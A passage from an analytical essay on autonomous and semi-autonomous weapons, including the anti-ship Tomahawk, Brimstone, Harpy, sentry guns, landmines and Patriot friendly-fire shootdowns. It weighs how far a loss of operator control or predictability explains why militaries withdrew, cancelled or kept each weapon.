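Those results look less bad to a commander who would be glad to sink any Soviet warship. If each enemy ship hit counts as 1 and each neutral ship hit subtracts c, the salvo scores 70 − 8c, which is positive unless a neutral ship counts almost nine times as heavily as an enemy one. A neutral ship probably would not count that heavily in a world war, but during a crisis in the Mediterranean with no war declared, sinking a single ferry might well outweigh everything the missiles achieved.

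Bryan McGrath, a naval strategist who trained on the missile in the 1980s, later recalled that the danger to merchant ships might have been acceptable in all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but that approval to fire was unlikely in anything less. He called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". This is one officer's recollection, but it fits the auditors' findings, and the restriction he describes probably mattered years before the missile was withdrawn.

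McGrath also objected that a missile that found no target was an expensive waste. The auditors put the programme cost at about $4.4 million per TASM, against $886,000 for a Harpoon. At $4.4 million each, the 61 apparent misses in the simulation come to about $268 million. McGrath wanted a future missile to have a datalink, the radio connection by which an operator sends commands to a weapon and receives its sensor data. The Navy's later anti-ship Tomahawk has one.

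### Why the withdrawal came in the 1990s

Poor discrimination explains why officers did not want to fire the missile, but not why the Navy gave it up when it did. The problem was worst around 1982, when the Navy fielded the TASM, and had eased by the end of the decade. Hess and Holland describe an improved satellite system that reported all surface ships, whether friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, within seconds. Equipping the whole fleet to receive the reports took years, but a ship with the equipment was close to the top row of the table.

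The Soviet threat was shrinking over the same period. Hess and Holland write that by the time the fleet had all its new receivers, the Soviet Union had sharply cut the deployment of surface warships to distant waters. In an April 1991 article quoted by Hatch and colleagues, the Navy's leaders wrote that they were no longer tied to planning for a global war at sea.

The missile's place in the fleet had never been secure. The 1981 audit found that nobody had officially approved the mission need and that the threat it was meant to counter was relatively low. Engel reports in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, a Naval War College study, that the missile's supporters in the Navy admitted in 1973 that they had no urgent military requirement for it. Aircraft carrier admirals opposed it because sinking distant ships was their aircraft's job. Their opposition may have left the missile with few defenders,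 but that opposition was about 20 years old by 1994 and cannot explain why the missile was withdrawn then.

The land-attack Tomahawk, meanwhile, had become famous. Of the 288 that American ships and submarines launched at Iraq in 1991, 282 made the transition to cruise flight, according to GAO's *Cruise Missiles*. Crews could not recall this missile in flight either, and it could not use a pilot's judgement to refine its aim, as an assessment of the war from the U.S. Naval Institute (1992) noted of cruise missiles.

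The two missiles shared most of an airframe, and neither had a link to its operator. The Navy embraced the one aimed at fixed buildings and gave up the one that had to find a moving ship among other ships. This suggests that the Navy would accept a missile it could not control after launch if it could predict the result. The comparison is imperfect, however, because in the early 1990s the United States had many buildings it wanted to hit and few enemy warships.

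The Harpoon helps to separate the two explanations. The Navy kept the missile after 1994, so it still wanted to be able to sink ships with missiles. A crew could not recall a Harpoon, but its short flight gave the target only a few minutes to move and left a much smaller area to search. This suggests that the long search was part of the TASM's problem. But the Harpoon also cost a fifth as much as the TASM and did not compete with the land-attack missile for space. The armoured launchers on older cruisers and destroyers held only eight Tomahawks per ship, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk, so every anti-ship version took the place of a land-attack one.

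Launcher space explains the TASM's withdrawal better than a shortage of missiles does. CSIS's *Tomahawk* dates its removal from warships to 1994. Yet after the Kosovo war of 1999, Lewis, a reporter for *Flight International*, found that the Navy had 500 deactivated TASMs and had only just ordered the conversion of 200 to land attack. If the Navy had withdrawn them because it urgently needed the airframes, it is unlikely to have left so many in storage for five years. Conversion also saved little money. It cost about $1.3 million a missile, against $1.5 million for a new one, because everything forward of the wing had to be replaced.

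Histories of the TASM explain its short life differently. The U.S. Naval Institute history attributes it to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away, while Naval Gazing notes that the Navy was quick to discard the missile once the Cold War ended. The two explanations are compatible. A war with the Soviet fleet was the one situation in which officers thought the risk to neutral ships worth taking. When that prospect faded, the missile had fewer targets worth hitting, and its remaining uses were in crises where a mistake would have very serious consequences. The TASM had stayed in service for 12 years despite poor target discrimination because the Soviet threat was strong. It might have remained in service after that threat faded if it could have reliably told a destroyer from a tanker.

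### Two loitering munitions that never reached units

Tacit Rainbow was an American attempt in the 1980s to build a weapon much like Israel's Harpy. Northrop designed it as a small jet drone that an aircraft would release outside the range of enemy air defences, and the Army planned a version for its rocket launchers. The drone would fly to an area chosen in advance, circle, and search for radar signals that matched those in its memory. When it detected one, it would dive at the source. If the operators switched off the radar to protect it, the drone could resume circling until they switched it on again.

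Tacit Rainbow was designed to wait for a radar to transmit, which made it hard to predict. The crew chose an area and a list of radar types before releasing it, and had no control over it afterwards. They could not know which radar would transmit first, or whether a friendly unit with a similar radar had moved into the area.

The Department of Defense cancelled the programme in 1991, after years of technical trouble and rising costs, while it was cutting many other weapons at the end of the Cold War. The main problem seems to have been that a small, complicated aircraft did not work reliably at an acceptable price. The Air Force and Navy also had the HARM missile for attacking radars. Cost and technical failure therefore explain the cancellation better than the absence of an operator does. Israel adopted the Harpy at about the same time, which also shows that the absence of an operator did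 not deter every military.

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was designed to hunt vehicles, which are harder to find than radars because a parked tank does not transmit signals. The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin therefore gave the munition a laser seeker that scanned the ground and built a three-dimensional image, which software compared with the stored shapes of tanks, missile launchers and other targets. A small jet engine let it search for about half an hour. When the software found a match, it set the warhead's detonation mode to suit the target, and the munition attacked.

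In the original design, nobody could intervene after release. The obvious fear was that the software would mistake one vehicle for another, or recognise a tank correctly but attack one from the wrong army. The second error is possible even with a perfect seeker, because an ally in a coalition war may drive the same Soviet-built tank as the enemy, making the two indistinguishable by shape.

McGrath's objection about waste hardly applies to LOCAAS, whose designers aimed for a price of around $30,000. Lockheed Martin later worked on a version with a two-way datalink, which should have answered the objection that nobody could stop the munition, but the Air Force still did not put it into production. The service was spending its money on other small munitions at the time, including the Small Diameter Bomb, which flies to a target that people have chosen. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the failure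 of some loitering munitions to get past development to a mixture of technical trouble, cost and controversy over autonomous targeting. That explanation fits LOCAAS better than any single cause, though it is hard to tell how much the controversy contributed.

### The Sergeant York and the latrine fan

The US Army wanted the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, to protect its tanks from low-flying jets and helicopters. Ford Aerospace mounted two 40-millimetre guns on an old tank chassis and added a radar derived from the F-16 fighter's. A computer sorted the radar contacts, ranked them by threat and turned the turret towards the most urgent one. The crew sat inside with an optical sight, and a gunner decided whether to fire, which makes the Sergeant York a semi-autonomous weapon.

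The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's troubles began with its radar, which was adapted from the F-16's. That radar was designed to detect aircraft from the air, but on a vehicle it had to detect helicopters hovering close to trees and hills, and reflections from the ground interfered with it. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook described a demonstration in 1982 at which the computer swung the guns towards the stand where American and British officers were watching, and the officers dived for cover. Ford said that water had got into the electronics when the vehicle was washed.

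In the better-known story, the gun mistook a latrine fan for a helicopter and locked on to it. Easterbrook, writing in the *Washington Monthly* in 1984, credits the story to Michael Duffy, a reporter for the newsletter *Defense Week*, and says Ford officials asked Duffy to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead. If so, the company disputed the type of fan but not the incident itself. The story is also technically plausible, since a radar that finds helicopters by the movement of their rotor blades could easily detect a fan.

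The story about the latrine fan is weaker evidence than people usually claim. Most readers get it second or third hand, and some versions combine it with the incident at the reviewing stand. "Locked on" could mean that the computer aimed the guns at the fan, or only that it listed the fan as a possible target. The weapon did not fire in either case, and a gunner who could see a latrine through the sight could easily have chosen not to fire at it.

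Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, cancelled the gun in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it. He said tests had shown only marginal improvements over existing weapons, not enough to justify the additional cost. Newer Soviet helicopters could also fire missiles from beyond the gun's range, a problem that no change to the computer could solve. Ineffectiveness and unpredictability overlap as explanations for the cancellation, because a gun that points at the wrong object is both ineffective and unpredictable. But Weinberger's reasoning did not depend on the crew losing control, and a gun that behaved predictably but still missed its targets would also have been cancelled.

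### Armed robots in Iraq and Syria

The American SWORDS robot and Russia's Uran-9 chose few or none of their own targets. They are relevant here because an operator controlled them whenever the equipment worked.

Foster-Miller built SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, by adapting a bomb-disposal robot. A soldier drove it by radio, searched for targets through its cameras and fired the gun. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground vehicle programmes, told a robotics conference that a gun had started moving when it was not supposed to. He said the gun had not fired and nobody was hurt. News sites soon reported that the Army had pulled its armed robots out of Iraq, and some suggested that the robots had turned their guns on American soldiers.

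*Popular Mechanics*, whose report of Fahey's remarks had started the story, published a correction within days. The robots were still in Iraq. Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller told the magazine that there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the Army certified the robot as safe in 2006. None involved software selecting a target. One came from a loose wire and another from a broken solder joint, and the company had since duplicated the wiring and doubled the soldering. The third happened when testers left the robot on a steep slope for two and a half hours. The motor overheated and shut down, and the robot slid backwards.

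The correction refutes the story of a rebellious robot, but the Army was still cautious. Soldiers used the machines from fixed positions behind sandbags, which gave up most of the advantage of a gun on tracks, and by most accounts never fired them in combat. Fahey warned that one really bad incident could set the technology back by 10 or 20 years. A manager who thinks like that will restrict a robot even after engineers have fixed its known faults. Money was also a factor. The Army never paid for more than a handful of these robots, and Foster-Miller was already offering a larger successor. Fear of losing control therefore explains the fixed positions better than it explains the small number of robots.

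The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle of about ten tonnes with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles. Its operators sit in a separate truck and find targets through the vehicle's cameras and thermal sights. Russia tested it in Syria, and in June 2018 Andrei Anisimov, an officer at a defence ministry research institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg. In built-up areas the operators could control the vehicle only out to 300 to 500 metres, far less than its makers had advertised. They lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions and for up to an hour and a half on two more.

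The two long failures matter much more than the 17 short ones. At the stated maximums, they total three hours, compared with 17 minutes for the short ones. An enemy can walk up to and capture a vehicle that stops responding for an hour and a half in a city, while a one-minute failure is a nuisance. The tests also found problems unrelated to the radio. The cannon fired late or failed to fire, parts of the running gear broke, and the vehicle could not shoot accurately on the move. The institute concluded that such robots would be unable to perform ordinary combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years.

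Russia officially accepted the Uran-9 for service in early 2019, about half a year after that presentation. In 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced plans for a first unit with 20 Uran-9s. Industry representatives said engineers had corrected the faults found in Syria. If the corrections restored reliable control, the case is consistent with the view that militaries insist on control. Otherwise, Russia adopted, at least on paper, a weapon that it knew its operators could lose control of. Official acceptance is a smaller commitment than buying the weapon in large numbers or sending it into battle, and prestige and export sales may have been sufficient reasons for it.

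### How well the records support the usual explanation

The ratings below reflect only how far problems with predictability or control caused each outcome. A weapon can have had serious problems of this kind and still get a low rating if the military had other sufficient reasons for its decision or adopted the weapon anyway.

| Weapon | Outcome | Support for loss of predictability or control as the cause | Rival explanation that fits best |
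|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Withdrawn from ships in 1994 | Moderate. Officers distrusted its discrimination, but the Navy fielded it for 12 years knowing of the problem. | End of the Soviet naval threat, with launcher space going to land-attack missiles |
| Tacit Rainbow | Cancelled in 1991 | Weak. Nobody could intervene after launch, but this does not appear to have decided the matter. | Cost and technical failure |
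| LOCAAS | Never fielded | Weak to moderate. Autonomous targeting was controversial, but a datalink did not rescue it. | Cost and competition from other munitions |
| Sergeant York | Cancelled in 1985 | Weak. The radar picked out wrong objects, but a gunner controlled the firing. | Poor performance for the money, and helicopters that could outrange it |
| SWORDS | Confined to fixed positions, few bought | Moderate for the restriction, weak for the small number bought | Lack of funding and a planned successor |
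| Uran-9 | Accepted for service in 2019 | None, since Russia did not reject it. The control failures are well documented. | Not applicable; prestige and exports may explain the acceptance |

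## Weapons that were kept after operator control was added

Weapons that stayed in use while operators gained more control over them offer a better comparison than cancelled ones, because their job is much the same before and after the change. The comparison is still imperfect, because engineers who add a datalink often add a camera or a better seeker too, and the enemy may also have changed.

### Torpedoes that listened for propellers

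In late 1941 the US Navy asked American scientists for a small torpedo that an aircraft could drop near a submerged U-boat and that would steer towards it by sound. The result, the Mark 24, circled at a set depth and detected sound through four underwater microphones spaced around its body. When propeller noise was loud enough, the torpedo turned towards the side where the noise was stronger. The aircrew had no contact with it after the drop.

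Such a simple seeker could not distinguish a U-boat from a friendly destroyer, and destroyers were often nearby, hunting the same U-boat. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a chapter in a history of American torpedoes, explains that the designers therefore had the depth control take over from the microphones if the torpedo rose above about 40 feet. Few ships' hulls reach that deep, so the torpedo could avoid friendly ships without having to identify them. This also prevented it from attacking a U-boat on the surface.

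The battery also limited the torpedo's range to two nautical miles, or about ten minutes at 12 knots, so it could never threaten more than about 13 square nautical miles of sea. Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when working alongside surface ships. These precautions sometimes failed, and one torpedo chased the British escort carrier HMS Biter.

The Mark 24 sank its first U-boat in May 1943, 17 months after work began. A 1946 US Navy study found that 204 were launched at submarines and sank 37, a success rate of 18 per cent, about twice that of depth charges dropped from aircraft. Fleming (2025) cites the Mark 24 in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* as an early example of a weapon that identifies and attacks targets automatically. But when an aircrew dropped it on a submarine they had just seen dive, it was closer to a semi-autonomous weapon, because the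 crew had chosen the target.

Submarines fired a version called the Mark 27 at enemy escorts. Its designers replaced the depth ceiling with a floor so that the torpedo would not attack the submarine below it. American crews fired 106 at escorts, and 33 hit, sinking 24 ships.

Germany's T5 homing torpedo, which entered service in 1943, protected its own side less well. It had to travel about 400 metres before it could lock on to a target. After that, according to a description in the U-boat Archive, a collection of wartime documents, its microphones overrode the set course whenever it came within range of a ship's noise (about 300 yards for an escort doing 15 knots). A torpedo that circled back could therefore home on the noise of the U-boat that had fired it. This may have sunk U-972, though it is unconfirmed, and U-862 had to crash-dive to escape its own torpedo.

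The U-boat command responded by ordering crews to dive to 60 metres and go silent after firing a T5. Crews could not watch the attack through the periscope at that depth, but the order required no change to the torpedo, and Germany kept using it. By one count, crews fired about 650 T5s and sank 77 ships. Those sinkings gave the navy a strong reason to accept the risk to its own boats, even if a T5 did sink U-972. Germany was also losing the Battle of the Atlantic by then, and theory predicts that a losing military will tolerate more danger from its own weapons.

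Nobody could recall any of these torpedoes, but an officer who released a Mark 24 knew that it should stay below 40 feet and within two miles, which was enough to make it usable near a convoy. Physical limits can therefore make a weapon predictable without a datalink, provided that friends and enemies are in different places, but on land they often use the same roads.

### Brimstone: the same missile with and without a laser

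Britain designed the Brimstone missile so that a pilot could attack a column of tanks and turn away before the enemy's air defences could respond. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, describes the original procedure. Before launch, the crew enter the search area, where the missile should start looking, and the distance at which it should destroy itself if it finds nothing. By setting a late starting point, they can send it safely over friendly troops. The missile then scans the ground with radar and compares what it detects with a library of targets. In trials in California in October 2005, 30 of 31 missiles hit.

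By then Britain was at war in Iraq and Afghanistan, against enemies who mostly had no tanks. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* points out that a pickup truck full of insurgents looks much like a school bus full of children to the missile's radar. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Brimstone can recognise buses and cars and reject them. Both accounts can be true, because a missile programmed to attack only armoured vehicles would ignore both the bus and the insurgents' truck, while one programmed to attack trucks might hit either.

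The rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until impact, and the radar-only missile did not allow this. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile had troubled military planners since it entered service. A later FlightGlobal report called the missile's seeker "incompatible with the rules of engagement" for those wars.

Brimstone's manufacturer, MBDA, added a second seeker that follows reflected laser light. A person in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile flies towards the spot. If a child walks into view, the person can usually steer the missile to empty ground by moving the laser. According to Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*, the Royal Air Force had large stocks of the original missile to convert, and crews could choose the guidance mode from the cockpit. Development cost about £10 million, compared with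 £370 million for the original missile, and each conversion cost another £35,000 to £45,000. The first operational flight with the new version took place over Iraq in December 2008.

The air force could hardly use its Brimstone missiles before laser guidance was added. During the Libyan war of 2011, it fired so many of the laser-guided version that its stock in the region at one point fell below ten.

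In the same war, the air force did without the laser against a large group of government armoured vehicles that NATO had found near Sebha. On 15 September 2011, British Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones at them using radar alone, and observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. The British government's announcement, *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, says that crews had previously fired the missile singly, with laser guidance, in Libya and Afghanistan.

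This is close to a proper test of the theory, because the air force had paid for both modes and allowed the radar-only one in some settings but not others. Legal advice could still explain the difference, since rules of engagement reflect law and politics as well as a commander's confidence in the weapon. Whether the radar-guided attack was autonomous is also debatable. NATO had located the vehicles beforehand, so the crews may have selected a specific target group under the American definition.

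However, besides adding operator control, the laser let crews attack buildings and unarmoured vehicles, which the radar-only missile could not do, and the air force needed a small weapon for such targets in any case. When the manufacturer at the time offered a laser-guided version in 2000, the defence ministry did not pursue it. Relying on an operator was also less dangerous for the crew over Afghanistan than it would have been in a war with a modern army. Insurgents had few weapons that could reach a jet, so its crew could stay and hold a laser on the target. Against Soviet air defences, the crew might not have survived long enough to do so.

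Britain has kept both operator control and a fire-and-forget mode for its Brimstone missile. MBDA's data sheet *Brimstone* (2017) lists both, and advertises operator control for restrictive rules of engagement. Britain has since sent Ukraine the older Brimstone as well as the newer Brimstone 2, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine received Brimstone 2 missiles from UK*. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air-power analyst Justin Bronk describes how the older version can find and attack tanks in an area its users assign. His description does not establish how Ukrainian crews have used it.

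### The Harpy sold without an operator

Sales of the Harpy suggest that militaries do not always insist on being able to stop a weapon. Israel developed it after using decoys and radar-hunting missiles to destroy Syrian air defences in Lebanon in 1982. It exported the Harpy widely, including to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, although nobody could call one back after launch. When the United States objected to Israel's upgrading of China's Harpies in 2004, it was concerned about the threat to Taiwan, not the lack of an operator.

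The Harpy's buyers did have some assurance about what it would hit. It attacks only radars whose signals match those in its memory, and civilians rarely operate air-defence radars. This restriction works somewhat like the Mark 24's depth limit, since it excludes most of the objects that the weapon should not attack. The Harpy still endangers friendly radars and people near enemy ones.

The Harop added a camera, an infrared sensor and a link to an operator, who can send it back to circling or order it to destroy itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that users seem to prefer operator control against valuable targets such as armoured vehicles. Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly under operator control, to hit six Armenian targets, including artillery and a bus carrying volunteers.

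A Harpy could not have found the bus, because a bus does not emit radar signals. The camera explains the Harop's appeal at least as well as operator control does, and a buyer could hardly have one without the other, because the operator needs the camera to see the target. The autonomous mode appears to be restricted to attacks on air defences. This may be because commanders trust the weapon more against radars, or because radars are the only targets it can find reliably on its own.

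Longer flight times may also have made an operator more valuable. The Harpy NG, another successor that can fly with or without an operator, can stay in the air for nine hours, compared with about two and a half for the original. If the chance of meeting a wrong target grows in proportion to time in the air, the Harpy NG is more than three times as likely to meet one, which gives a commander more reason to want someone watching. No buyer's records show that this was the motive.

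According to the same survey, the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that, like the Harpy, it could not control at all times. Other militaries bought the Harpy, so this looks like one service's threshold rather than a condition that all militaries share.

### A sentry gun with a password

The Super aEgis II is a 12.7-millimetre machine gun on a motorised mount, built by the South Korean company DODAAM to guard borders and bases. Its cameras can supposedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. In the original design, the gun would challenge an intruder through a loudspeaker and then fire without an operator. It recognises people mainly by heat and movement, so it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

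Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that prospective buyers of DODAAM's gun worried it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then offered three settings. In the most restrictive, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. In the second, the gun acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, it works unsupervised. According to the company, every customer had chosen the most restrictive setting.

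This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that buyers objected to a lack of control, but it comes from a manufacturer with an interest in sounding responsible. The customers' settings are secret and easy to change, and sources disagree about who the customers are. Boulanin and Verbruggen list Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and say the gun has never been in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas because the armistice forbids it. But StrategyPage (2020) reports that the South Korean army bought most of the guns for use there. It agrees that a distant operator normally controls them, although each operator handles several, which could leave little time for any one decision.

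Waiting for an operator's decision hinders a sentry gun much less than an air-defence gun. Someone running at 15 kilometres an hour needs almost nine minutes to cover 2.2 kilometres, whereas a ship's crew may have about half a minute to deal with a missile. The buyers could therefore insist on a human decision without making the gun useless. That may also be why two other sentry guns, Samsung's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, reportedly only alert an operator, who decides whether to fire.

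Some buyers want a person to approve each shot even when time is short. The US Marine Corps has ordered a prototype of the Bullfrog, a machine gun that uses AI to find and track drones. TechSpot reports that the gun presents each target to an operator for approval, though this too comes from the manufacturer.

The desire to sell more guns explains DODAAM's decision just as well as caution does. A gun with three settings suits customers with different laws, allies and tolerance for risk, and a software setting costs little to provide. Keeping the unsupervised mode suggests that the company was trying to widen its market rather than taking a position on whether such guns should exist. The buyers' requests are still evidence of what militaries want, because the company had built the gun without safeguards and changed it only when buyers asked.

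### The Tomahawk's return to the sea

The US Navy withdrew its first anti-ship Tomahawk, the TASM, in 1994. The Maritime Strike Tomahawk has the same role but can communicate in flight. It is a modified Block IV, a land-attack version that entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. Controllers can use the link to redirect a Block IV to another target or order it to circle and wait. In October 2016 the Navy approved a plan to add a new seeker for hitting ships, according to *FY17 Navy Programs*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

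The link lets an operator stop the missile, but it also helps the missile find its target, so it can make an attack much more predictable even if the operator never calls it off. During the TASM's half-hour flight, the area where a 30-knot ship could be grew to about 707 square nautical miles. If a patrol aircraft sends the missile a new position five minutes before it arrives, the ship can have moved only 2.5 nautical miles, and the area shrinks to about 20 square nautical miles. With one neutral ship in every 100 square nautical miles, the expected number of neutral ships in the area falls from seven to 0.2.

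The growth of China's fleet explains the timing of the Navy's plan to use the Tomahawk against ships better than the addition of a link does. The Navy had missiles with links for 12 years before it approved the plan, and Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* notes that the Navy dropped a proposal for an interim anti-ship missile from its 2014 budget. The link may have made the missile acceptable once the Navy needed it, but the new seeker came at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

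The Navy sought autonomy as well as operator control. Defense Industry Daily describes plans for the Tomahawk to find moving targets by itself at the end of its flight, partly by homing on their radar signals. It also reports concern that an enemy could cut the missile's communications. The Navy was also acquiring the LRASM, a newer anti-ship missile that Boulanin and Verbruggen list among the few guided missiles with some freedom to select targets.

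### Spider and the landmine

Brimstone, the Harop and the Super aEgis II all kept an autonomous mode after operator control was added. Their users wanted the option of operator control, which is a weaker demand than refusing any weapon that lacks it. The LOCAAS version with a datalink was not adopted even though it allowed operator control, so control was not always enough to secure adoption.

Landmines fit the usual explanation even less well. Armies laid millions of them in the twentieth century even though they couldn't control who would step on them. The U.S. General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that American forces had used nearly 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and that some commanders had been reluctant to use them for fear of killing their own soldiers or blocking their movement.

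Those mines were designed to destroy themselves after a set time, from four hours to 15 days. Like the Mark 24's battery, the timer limited how long the weapon was dangerous, but it did not limit whom the weapon could kill during that time.

Politics was a major reason the United States looked for an operator-controlled alternative to anti-personnel mines. President Clinton declined to sign the 1997 treaty banning the mines, but he told the Department of Defense to look for replacements and aimed to join by 2006 if it found them. One result was Spider, a set of small grenade launchers that soldiers place on the ground with tripwires. When someone disturbs a wire, Spider sends a radio signal to an operator, who decides whether to fire.

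The early design also had a "battlefield override" that would have let soldiers set Spider to fire without an operator when someone touched a wire. Human Rights Watch and some members of Congress objected that this would turn Spider back into a landmine, and the Army gave up the feature. Unlike Brimstone and the Super aEgis II, Spider lost its automatic mode altogether, and much of the pressure to remove it came from outside the Army.

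The Army also gained from the change. Soldiers can switch Spider off to let their own side through, then collect it and use it elsewhere. But they must keep an operator within radio range, and they need a separate way to see who has touched the wire. An enemy who jams the radio may be able to walk through. Conventional mines don't have these weaknesses, which is one reason some officers wanted to keep both.

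American policy on anti-personnel mines has since changed direction several times.

| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | End their use outside Korea by 2003 |
| 2004 | Bush | Give up mines without a self-destruct timer after 2010, but keep the others for use anywhere |
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Commanders may use mines with timers anywhere |
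| 2022 | Biden | No use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2025 | Trump | Defence secretary orders an end to the geographical limits |

In 2024 President Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, despite the limits on American use. The latest change came in December 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo that reversed the 2022 policy and called for a new one, according to the *Washington Post*.

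The mines changed little between 2014 and 2025, so a change in their predictability cannot explain the policy reversals. Changes in the president's party and in the perceived threat from Russia and China match the timing of the reversals much better. When the first Trump administration lifted the limits in 2020, it argued that the limits could put American troops at a severe disadvantage in a war, but it still required the mines to have a self-destruct timer.

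American forces' use of mines fits the usual explanation better. They could legally use mines with timers in Iraq and Afghanistan throughout the decade after 2004, but campaigners who track mine use have found only one American use of an anti-personnel mine since 1991, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Commanders may have distrusted mines on roads that their own troops and civilians used every day. They also had little need for mines against insurgents, who rarely attacked in large formations.

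In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to leave the mine-ban treaty, after more than a decade as members, because they feared a Russian attack. They wanted the option of using mines again, even though mines had become no better at recognising soldiers since they joined.

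## What accident inquiries found

Accident inquiries can often show whether the person at the controls could have stopped a weapon in time. Investigators use recordings, wreckage and witnesses to reconstruct what a crew saw and find the moments when someone could have stepped in. Procurement and policy records show which weapons militaries accepted, but they seldom include this information.

Accident inquiries cannot establish how often such operator failures happen, because inquiries follow disasters. When a crew recognises a false alarm and holds its fire, usually nobody investigates. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the operator's role through three airliners that air-defence crews shot down and the American Patriot system's attacks on friendly aircraft. Such cases show how operators fail, but not how often they succeed. Hawley (2017), a US Army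 psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, similarly argues in *Patriot Wars* that specialists can predict very well what kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but very poorly how many they will make and when.

### How the Patriot came to fire automatically

The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a crew in a control station oversees the launch of interceptor missiles. The system is a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, and an operator-supervised weapon in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it.

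According to Hawley, engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly and civilian aircraft and the computer is much more likely to misidentify something. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

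The Army changed its mind about automatic operation during the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot crews did not have time to work through every step of intercepting a ballistic missile, so they switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, though none were shot down. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a software fault kept a Patriot battery from engaging a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024) cites this case in an article on military accidents.

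The Army nevertheless returned confident in the automatic mode, and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the mode. After the shootdowns of 2003, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army had therefore used the weapon for 11 years after one of its own specialists described its likely failures. It did so because it believed the system was reliable, so it was acting on perceived predictability.

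### A Tornado classified as a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery shot it down at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes on radars, because of its flight path and its failure to identify itself as friendly. The crew therefore saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado also met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

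Several other checks could have corrected the mistake.

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave its crew no warning |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit |
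| Flight route | Planners had not allowed for the positions of Patriot batteries |
| The crew's own judgement | The crew had about a minute, and the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system |

The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although the Tornado might not have answered the unencrypted signal either if its equipment had lost power. The board also described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the unit was on its own. According to the board, the crew decided to launch.

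The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile cannot safely wait. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, so the minute the crew had to decide was only part of the time in which someone with better information might have noticed the error.

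American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This makes the case more troubling for anyone who relies on operator control, because the crew had the authority to hold fire and followed their procedures, but still killed two allies.

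### An F/A-18 and an order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, had written home that avoiding the Patriots was one of his main concerns. On 2 April he was flying his F/A-18 back to its aircraft carrier when a Patriot's radar, probably because of electromagnetic interference, showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched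 for the missile and found White's aircraft instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed him. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

The standby rule was intended to give operators more control, but under it, preparing the launchers also permitted them to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. He had a working switch and the authority to use it, but he did not accurately understand what the system would do when he used it. This is why operator control cannot fully replace predictability.

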